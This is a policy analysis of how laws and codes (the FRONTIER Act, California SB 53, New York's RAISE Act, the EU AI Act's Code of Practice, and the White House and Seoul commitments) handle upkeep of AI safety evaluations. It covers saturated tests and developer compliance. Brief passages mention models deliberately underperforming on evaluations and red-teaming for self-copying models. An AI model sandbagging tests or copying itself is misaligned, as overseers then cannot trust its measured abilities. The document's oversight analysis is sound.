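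The 72-hour reporting period starts only after an evaluator has found a danger. If a saturated or faulty test misses the danger, there is nothing to report. The published accounts of the draft mention no duty to maintain tests. They also omit its size thresholds, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes from the June framework.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Earlier that year it had published a blueprint for a federal law that would include evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated ..." Working tests are surely one of those prerequisites. If two companies' hacking tests have decayed in different ways, a regulator would learn very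 little from comparing their reports.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than Anthropic's framework by dealing directly with outdated methods. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the largest developers control catastrophic risks adequately. To get a licence, an evaluator would submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods and explaining how these would "keep pace with technological and organizational changes in frontier model development." The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if it found that technology had made the evaluator's methods obsolete.

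The bill imposes a duty of upkeep on evaluators, but not on developers. A developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it once a year, updating it only if the developer thought that appropriate. The framework would have to explain how the developer assesses whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but the bill doesn't require that the tests behind the assessment still work.

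A regulator could fill some of this gap. The department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could include upkeep among them. A licensed evaluator could also report a developer's outdated tests as a weakness in its "risk-monitoring". The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether that was enough. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must correct the weakness.

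The threat of losing a licence could discourage evaluators from admitting faults in their tests. OpenAI publicly backed away from SWE-bench Pro, which is how a tester should behave. But an evaluator that made a similar admission under the FRONTIER Act would give the department evidence that its methods were obsolete, so it might prefer to repair the test quietly or avoid looking for faults. A rule protecting evaluators who promptly disclose and repair faults would give them a better incentive.

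A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run the testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and would hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would presumably have to maintain the tests it ran, so the bill would make upkeep the government's job without requiring developers to maintain their own tools. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, is closer to Anthropic's approach. It would require large developers to publish a risk framework, obtain a form of third-party audit and not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

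On 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a regulator could enforce a duty of upkeep if Parliament wrote one into the bill.

Requiring tests without requiring upkeep could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." The Center's survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Together, these points suggest that under a testing law, a developer could run a required test that has stopped working and then tell customers and courts that it passed. The FRONTIER Act would add to this protection by making licensed evaluators immune from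 lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. A legislature that makes testing compulsory therefore has a strong reason to deal with upkeep in the same law.

### Would the law go stale?

Supporters say a law can require developers to keep maintaining their evaluation tools without permanently specifying what that work involves. This is their reply to opponents who say legislation can't keep up with the tests. Ho, Martin and Tagal argue in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that governance needs "legally grounded, ongoing evaluation" in place of occasional technical checks. A duty of upkeep suits that idea well because the duty is also ongoing.

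An agency can also revise its rules without waiting for Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. But to change them, it would have to follow the normal federal procedure, which includes publishing a proposal and considering comments. If a regulation had required METR's enlarged suite in January 2026, a yearly review could have left that requirement in force for most of a year after the suite had stopped being very informative.

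The definitions in these bills could become outdated as easily as a list of tests. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If it does, the law would not cover some dangerous models, and the department couldn't fix this by regulation because it could only raise the threshold, not lower it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same number, and Congress would have to approve any new definition by joint resolution. Supporters of a legal duty can avoid naming tests, but they still have to define whom the duty covers, and they haven't found a lasting way to do that.

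### Who writes the rules?

Critics also suspect large developers of asking for rules that suit them. A company with thousands of staff can afford compliance more easily than a new rival. The $15 million of upkeep in the earlier example is 3% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but 0.3% for one earning $5 billion. Size thresholds partly answer this objection by exempting the smallest companies. They don't help a company just above the threshold, and they weaken the argument about careless developers. A legislature could ease this trade-off by paying for shared tests that smaller companies could use.

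A federal law might also replace stricter state laws. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed California's bill SB 53 in 2025, saying that AI advances "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its October draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

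This may be consistent with Anthropic's June position, although Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls it a contradiction. In June the company accepted that a federal law could displace state rules on specific subjects if the law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. So the dispute is about whether the draft is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

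ARI wants government to have the final say on standards, because "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them." Yet ARI's condition on state laws repeats several sentences of Anthropic's June framework almost word for word, including the statement that federal law shouldn't "displace state law by implication". The two may have drawn on a common source, and the wording protects the states. Still, the overlap shows how easily language that a company prefers, or just shares, can end up in its critics' proposals.

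On upkeep, a company's proposed rules deserve scrutiny for what they omit. A developer that wanted credit for testing without spending much would favour a law that counted tests regardless of their quality. Anthropic's framework includes no duty to maintain evaluation tools, but that doesn't prove a selfish motive, since a drafter could easily overlook the issue in such a young field. Legislators can add the duty regardless of who wrote the first draft.

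### Can regulators judge the tests?

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In December 2025 the state comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Regulating safety evaluations would be much harder, because a leading AI model can do thousands of tasks, while a hiring tool does only one.

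Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that test results get less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). "It's a mess," she said. If specialists struggle to tell whether a test works, an inspector may accept the developer's word that it does.

The usual reply is that outside evaluators can do the technical work, but an agency that licenses evaluators still has to judge them. The industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledges that outsiders can supply expertise or capacity that a developer lacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would still decide whether every part of an evaluator's plan was adequate and whether its methods had become obsolete, though they could call on expert panels. There may also be too few evaluators to license. Developers would not have to hire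 one until at least a year after the first licence went to an organisation able to take on a client, so a shortage could delay the whole scheme.

It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent, because they currently sign contracts with the companies they assess. Anthropic suggests that companies could pay into a common fund and that an agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. ARI would have the government do the assessments at first and gradually hand them over to private evaluators if a healthy market develops.

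A regulator could inspect some upkeep without much expertise. It is unlikely to repeat an audit like OpenAI's for every test, but an official with modest training could ask for the records of such an audit, see when it took place, and check whether the faulty tasks had been removed. The official could also see from a score of 97% that a test had little room left to show improvement. Judging whether testers had got the most out of a model is much harder, and the regulator would probably need help from the evaluators who depend on developers for work.

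## The case for a legal duty that leaves the methods open

Supporters of a middle position want a law requiring every large developer to maintain the means to evaluate its models, including qualified staff, money, computing time, records and access for outsiders. Experts would choose the tests and could replace them without waiting for a legislature.

A legal duty to use informative tests is attractive because legislators would not have to amend the law when a test turned out to be uninformative. Such a duty would have obliged developers to stop relying on SWE-bench Pro once OpenAI had published its audit of the benchmark.

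### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about how much detail to put into a law. Louis Kaplow's article *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the work involved in two approaches. A rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that until afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because officials have to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what counts as excessive and a court may have to decide. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time, and standards conduct that is rare or varied.

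A simplified version of his comparison helps with upkeep. Suppose a rule costs *a* to write and stays useful for *T* years, and the law covers *n* evaluations a year. If applying a standard costs *s* more each time than applying a rule, the rule is cheaper when

$$\frac{a}{T} < ns$$

If a rule costs $1 million to write, and a standard would add $100,000 to each of 30 evaluations a year, the rule has to last at least four months to be worth writing. These figures are invented, but they show why different parts of upkeep may need different kinds of law. A requirement to keep test records for ten years would easily last long enough, but a requirement to use METR's January 2026 suite would not, because the suite was nearly saturated about a month later. The formula also overstates the case for rules, since it ignores the harm that a dangerous model might do while an outdated rule is still in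 force.

Standards have a drawback for developers, who may learn only after a release that the regulator considers their hacking test inadequate.

### Regulating the planning

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three kinds of regulation by the stage at which government steps in. Government can tell a firm which technology or methods to use, or it can limit the harm that results and let the firm decide how to stay within the limit. It can also require the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. They draw on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They argue that this approach makes most sense when firms differ too much for one method to suit them all and government can't easily measure the outcome.

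Safety evaluations meet both conditions. Developers use different harnesses and build different products. The most important outcome is a catastrophe that a better test would have prevented, and a regulator can't wait for enough such catastrophes to compare companies.

The weakness of this approach is that a firm can write an impressive plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer therefore separate the duty to plan from the duty to carry out the plan, and expect government to check more closely where a firm's interests differ from the public's. Hacking tests are one such case, because an accurate score can delay a release.

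### Letting practice harden into law

Even a legislature that leaves the methods open needs some idea of what good practice is. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can provide it. In the sequence he describes, individual companies first write internal policies. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did in the White House commitments of 2023. Companies discover which methods work, and those methods become best practice. If too few companies follow them, or they prove insufficient, lawmakers make them binding and perhaps add to them, with some evidence by then that the rule is workable.

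Best practice can matter in court even before such a law is finished. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers rechecked their hacking tasks every few months, a developer that never did might struggle to defend itself after an accident.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that the governor signed in September 2025, takes this approach. According to the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also notes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claim to do.

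Upkeep is at an earlier stage, since the signatories of the September 2026 accord have not yet agreed on common practices for it. A legislature that waited for best practice might wait a long time. Wildeford himself doubts there will be time for the whole sequence with AI. Aviation had decades to develop its safety standards, while AI often goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years. He also thinks the first failure could be too large to learn from, so governments may have to act early and risk some bad trade-offs.

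*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, and those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report defends an approach first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The disclosures also give lawmakers evidence for the next law.

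Trusting developers to choose their own safety tests is the easier part, since they already do. Verifying their claims is harder because someone outside the company has to check whether the tests still work. The laws now in force differ most on this point.

### The EU's code and the law behind it

The European Union's rules come closest to the middle position. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 because the act is vague about what its duties mean in practice.

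A company must obey the act whether or not it signs the code. Regulators presume that a signatory that adheres to the code complies with the act, which reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company that declines to sign, as Meta said it would, must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $150 million.

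The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers dangerous abilities. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. By Kaplow's reasoning, such a small group favours a standard, because few companies would benefit from the work of writing detailed rules.

#### When signatories must test

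Each signatory writes a safety framework and, under Measure 1.2, assesses risk throughout a model's life. It runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or training, or when the model gets access to new tools. It does a full risk assessment before releasing the model, and again if it has reason to think its justification for the release no longer holds.

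Only the full assessment has to meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3. This leaves a gap, because the results of the lighter tests help determine whether a full assessment is due. If a lighter test is saturated, it may miss the increase in ability that should have prompted the full assessment.

Measure 7.6 partly closes the gap. Its grounds for a new assessment include major improvements in evaluation methods and developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted", meaning that the results no longer reliably show how the model behaves outside the test. If either undermines the case for the release, the developer must reassess the model even if the model itself hasn't changed. This is the nearest the code comes to an express duty of upkeep, but it applies only when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something is wrong.

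Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance when a model's abilities haven't changed. Under Measure 1.3, they must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do this at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if they have reason to doubt the framework. Every framework update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed.

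These intervals are long relative to the pace of AI progress. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, they will grow by a factor of about 2.6 in six months and about seven in a year.

#### Who does the work

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing these risks and to give the people responsible appropriate resources. Measure 8.2 lists staff, money, information and computing power. A signatory can meet the requirement on responsibility by, among other things, giving at least one senior executive the job of monitoring risk management and keeping that person out of research and product development. That executive would have less reason to treat a repaired hacking test as an obstacle to a launch.

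Appendix 3 requires evaluations to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", so testers have to improve their methods whenever attackers do, even if the text of the requirement stays the same.

The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question. The qualifications suggested in the appendix are a doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. The team must get adequate model access, staffing and computing budgets, and "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" its evaluations. The appendix gives twenty business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most methods.

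The code expressly requires the engineering budget to cover enough support "to inspect model evaluation results to identify and fix software bugs", and to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Much of the routine upkeep of an evaluation fits that description, so a manager who cut the engineers doing it would be removing support that the code requires.

The code also deals with some other kinds of decay. Evaluations must have internal validity, which means that the results are accurate within the test itself. The glossary lists examples of how to demonstrate this, including keeping test data out of training, rerunning tests in different environments, and explaining how the developer creates and manages new evaluations. A signatory can offer other evidence. Measure 4.1 addresses saturation less directly. A developer must divide each of the main risks into measurable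 levels, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. A test on which the model already scores close to 100% can't measure such a level.

#### What officials can see

Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's risks. They must also describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must keep documentation for at least ten years after the model's release.

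Five samples reveal more than one might expect. If a share *b* of the tasks is faulty, the chance that at least one faulty task appears among five is

$$1-(1-b)^5$$

If 30% of tasks are faulty, roughly the level OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, the chance of seeing a faulty one is 83%. If 5% are faulty, the chance is only 23%, and an official would need 59 samples to raise it to 95%. The office may ask for more samples, but it still needs someone who can recognise a faulty task, which in OpenAI's audits took several engineers per problem.

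#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. One exempts a developer that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint a suitable evaluator. That developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. Suppose both score 97% on a saturated hacking test. The new model could be much better at hacking and still meet this condition, which helps the developer avoid the outside review that might have revealed that the test was saturated. To prevent this, the code requires state-of-the-art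 benchmarks and rules out the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds for concern. But a developer that neglects its tests is less likely to discover such grounds.

How much an outsider can find also depends on access, and the code mostly asks for "adequate" or "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make this more precise with three levels:

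- At AL1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but get little information about it. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- At AL2, they also get substantial information and a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to different words. This might suit a release with a large jump in ability.
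- At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access to the internals, and can retrain the model to see what it is capable of. This might suit a still larger jump, or a case where the release depends on the results.

The researchers link AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to the "state of the art" and AL3 to methods that go further. The code's definition of "appropriate" allows all three, so a developer could argue that AL1 was enough. Evaluators often have little time. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

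More access would help with upkeep, because outsiders who see a developer's internal results and methods can look for blind spots in its tests. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to older models so that they can repeat earlier runs, which METR couldn't always do after revising its suite. Developers would have to spend staff time on supervision and accept some risk of leaks, but Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably deal with both problems.

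### California's SB 53

California relies more heavily on the developer's own plan. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors, industry best practices and updates to the framework. Maintaining evaluation tools isn't one of them, so a company could address all ten without promising to recheck any evaluation tasks. The law also doesn't require qualified evaluators or a minimum budget.

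The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but private parties can't sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.02% of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3%.

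Lawmakers also exempted false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly reports a low score from a faulty hacking test may therefore avoid liability. But a court might find it unreasonable to trust a test that nobody had checked for a year. Such a ruling would create something like a duty to maintain tests, though the developer would learn of it only afterwards, as often happens with Kaplow's standards.

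Detecting violations is another problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law binds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but it also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models.

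### Newer state laws

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it the following March. IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amendment brought the act "neatly into alignment with California". *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) likewise finds only minor but meaningful differences between the two laws.

Outside evaluation has been the hardest part to agree on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, reports that the first version of RAISE required it, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois then made outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315, so an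 evaluator there will at least have a chance to notice a worn-out test.

California has since passed two laws on the subject. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The laws increase the supply of outside assessors but don't seem to require developers to use them, since the recommendations Newsom released on 18 November propose such a requirement.

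The table compares what the laws require. A dash means the item is not among the core duties CSIS identifies or, in the last two rows, not in the Random Lengths News description.

| Law or code | Must tools be current? | Must staff be qualified? | Must the developer provide money? | Must it keep records? | Must it admit outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, full assessments need state-of-the-art evaluations | Yes, with suggested qualifications | Yes, adequate staff, computing and engineering budgets | Yes, for at least ten years | Yes, with two exemptions |
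| California SB 53 | No, only the framework needs a yearly review | No | No | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | No, but it must disclose how far it used them |
| New York RAISE Act | Only the framework needs regular updates | – | – | – | No, but it must disclose whether it used them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only the framework needs regular updates | – | – | – | Yes |
| California SB 813 | – | – | – | – | Sets up a framework for verification organisations |
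| California AB 1405 | – | Sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity | – | – | Sets up a registry of auditors |

Like the middle position, the American laws don't prescribe methods, but they leave out most of the capacity that it calls for. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American approach, arguing that governments should begin by making transparency compulsory because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. The EU code suggests that a legislature could require more without prescribing tests. For example, a requirement to fund a qualified team would remain useful even as particular benchmarks became outdated.

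### Who decides what is state of the art?

Much of the EU code depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. That standard goes beyond "best practice", which is whatever providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. A saturated hacking test that every developer relies on could still count as best practice, but it wouldn't be state of the art if researchers had published something better.

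Neither the act nor the code makes clear who decides that a method is better. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that the wider community of experts should decide, through peer review, independent reproduction of results or structured expert judgement. To qualify, a method would also have to be available to developers, proportionate in its costs and open to independent checks. Anyone could submit evidence to the AI Office, which would decide, with help from a scientific panel if needed, and enter the method in a register.

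A register would make developers less uncertain about what the office expects, but it would also bring back some of the problems of a legal list of tests. The office might well have listed SWE-bench Pro while OpenAI was recommending it, so it would need to remove entries as quickly as it added them.

The office may not have the staff for this. In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the code warned that following developments at the forefront of AI was "nobody's job" there. They asked the Commission to set up a unit to do this and to expand the AI safety team to 100 people. Suitable experts are scarce, and companies want them too. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

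Developers also have mixed reasons to improve the standard. A company that publishes a better hacking test may welcome a stricter standard for its competitors but not for itself. If it keeps the test private, the office may never learn that a better test exists. The code encourages signatories to advance the state of the art, and The Future Society would accept partial disclosure where full publication would be dangerous or would spoil the test.

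A harder problem arises when no good test exists. "State of the art" is relative to what is available, so a developer could meet that standard with a nearly saturated test if every alternative were worse. METR's saturated suite shows that even a leading evaluator can run out of suitable tasks. Measure 4.1 of the code addresses this by requiring developers to include a safety margin for weaknesses in their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, so a poor test should make them more cautious. But the developers choose the size of the margin, and the code requires only that it be "appropriate".

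### Can a developer rewrite its own plan?

Suppose a company promises in its SB 53 framework to recheck its hacking tasks every three months. The work becomes expensive, and the company changes "every three months" to "periodically". It doesn't need anyone's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making it. After the change, the Attorney General can enforce only the weaker promise.

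The company would still be liable for breaking the old promise while it was in force, it couldn't knowingly mislead the public about its compliance, and critics could attack its justification for the change. These limits matter, but the law also gives a cautious company a reason to be vague from the start, because a specific promise is easier to break. A company that never mentions rechecking tasks takes on less legal risk than one that promises to do it and falls behind once.

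California left itself little power to raise the minimum by regulation. The Department of Technology will review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the Legislature. FPF's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions directly. Even then, the Attorney General could have changed whom the law covers but not what a framework must contain.

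Under the EU code, a developer gains less by rewriting its framework. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art" after every update, and Appendix 3 applies whatever the framework contains. A signatory that dropped its quarterly checks would still have to run valid tests and fund the engineers who repair them. It would also have to explain the change in its changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days. If it left the code, Article 55 would still apply.

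Signatories have more freedom over how much risk to accept. CSET points out that they set their own risk levels, although it expects the duty to define them in advance to stop companies from adjusting them just before a release. But Measure 1.3 of the code allows updates "as appropriate" and sets no waiting period between relaxing a threshold and releasing a model. A developer could maintain its hacking test well and still raise the score at which extra safeguards apply, if it could justify the new level to the AI Office.

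## Whether developers keep their commitments about evaluation

Revising a promise is different from breaking it, but the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a company has promised to recheck its hacking tasks every three months. If it does the work but publishes nothing, it has kept the promise, but nobody outside can see that. If it announces that it will now recheck every six months, it has openly revised the promise. If it loses interest and leaves the old promise on its website, the promise has lapsed. If it skips a check that was due and releases a model anyway, it has breached the promise.

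Whether a company has breached a commitment or let it lapse depends largely on the wording. A company that promises to do something "every three months" breaks its promise on a particular day, whereas a promise to do it "regularly" can lapse without a clear date. The remedies should differ too. A disclosure rule would be enough for the company that did the work in private, and a revision may be sensible, as OpenAI's withdrawal of its advice on SWE-bench Pro was. Penalties are mainly useful against lapses and breaches.

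### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. This testing would cover dangers including biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run.

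The White House's September text ties these duties to public releases, so a company that tested well at launch had no clear duty to test again until its next major model. The signatories also promised to advance research on red-teaming, which is the closest the commitments come to a promise to maintain evaluation tools.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

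The companies averaged 53.3%, with scores ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This fits the earlier worry that voluntary measures work best on companies that are already careful.

Most of the 30 indicators have nothing to do with testing. They cover subjects such as watermarks, child protection and AI education. Five of them bear directly on evaluation, and the companies did worse on these:

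| Evidence sought | Companies that had published it | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming for misuse, societal and national security risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 7 |
| Organised red-teaming by outsiders | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI | 8 |
| Red-teaming for every danger the commitments list | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
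| Safety evaluations of severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 5 |

That comes to 27 points out of a possible 80, or 34%. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned all 10 of their possible points, and the other 14 companies earned 17 out of 70, or 24%. Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce earned none.

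All 16 companies, however, had published what their models or products could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing a product's abilities also advertises it.

#### What the zeros mean

Of the 16 companies, only five met the indicator on reporting safety evaluations. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety tests but scored zero, because the researchers required tests for severe risks, such as chemical or nuclear weapons and harm to children, and didn't count tests for toxic or biased language alone. For the remaining six companies, the researchers found no published safety evaluations of the company's own models or products.

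Missing evidence also does not prove a breach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing anything about it, and only the commitment on reporting required publication. A company that scored zero for internal red-teaming may therefore have done a lot of it.

That excuse doesn't work for the safety evaluations, because companies promised to publish them, which can't be done in private. A company could still say that releasing the details would have been irresponsible, an exception the commitment allowed, or that it had no model covered by the commitment.

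The commitments that companies signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The researchers scored Microsoft, a July signatory, on Phi-4, a fairly small model that Microsoft could reasonably say was never covered. Some of the 11 zeros are probably lapses or breaches, but the public record doesn't show which ones.

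#### How far to trust the scores

Some of the scoring was generous. The commitment called for outside experts to help test every major new release, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for outside red-teaming because they had taken part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

Companies also got points for promises that didn't apply to them. Anthropic, for example, received all four points for watermarking audio and images because it made no models that produced either. By a count from the researchers' tables, 36 of the 256 points awarded were for such promises. The companies met just under 50% of the indicators that did apply to them.

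The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the items. If each had given points to half the items at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. A company and its critics would presumably disagree more often, because they have more at stake.

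The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed first scored higher, but they may have been testing carefully before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, signatories should publish what they have done about each part of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken. Such a page doesn't prove that the work was done well, but other companies could make one with little effort to show work they already do.

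### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul. They included some of the White House group, along with xAI and developers from outside the United States, such as France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to consider results from outside evaluators where appropriate, and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

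The signatories also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess risks. This promise covers upkeep more directly than anything in the White House commitments, but it sets no amount, date or test of success, so a company could neglect its evaluation tools for a long time before anyone could show that it had broken the promise.

The deadline for frameworks was easier to check. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. It published the finished framework in August, about three months after its own deadline.

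Google's case is more disputed. In March 2025 it publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, but published a report on the model's safety only some weeks later. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes civil society groups' concern that Google DeepMind's novel way of releasing models failed to meet its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers.

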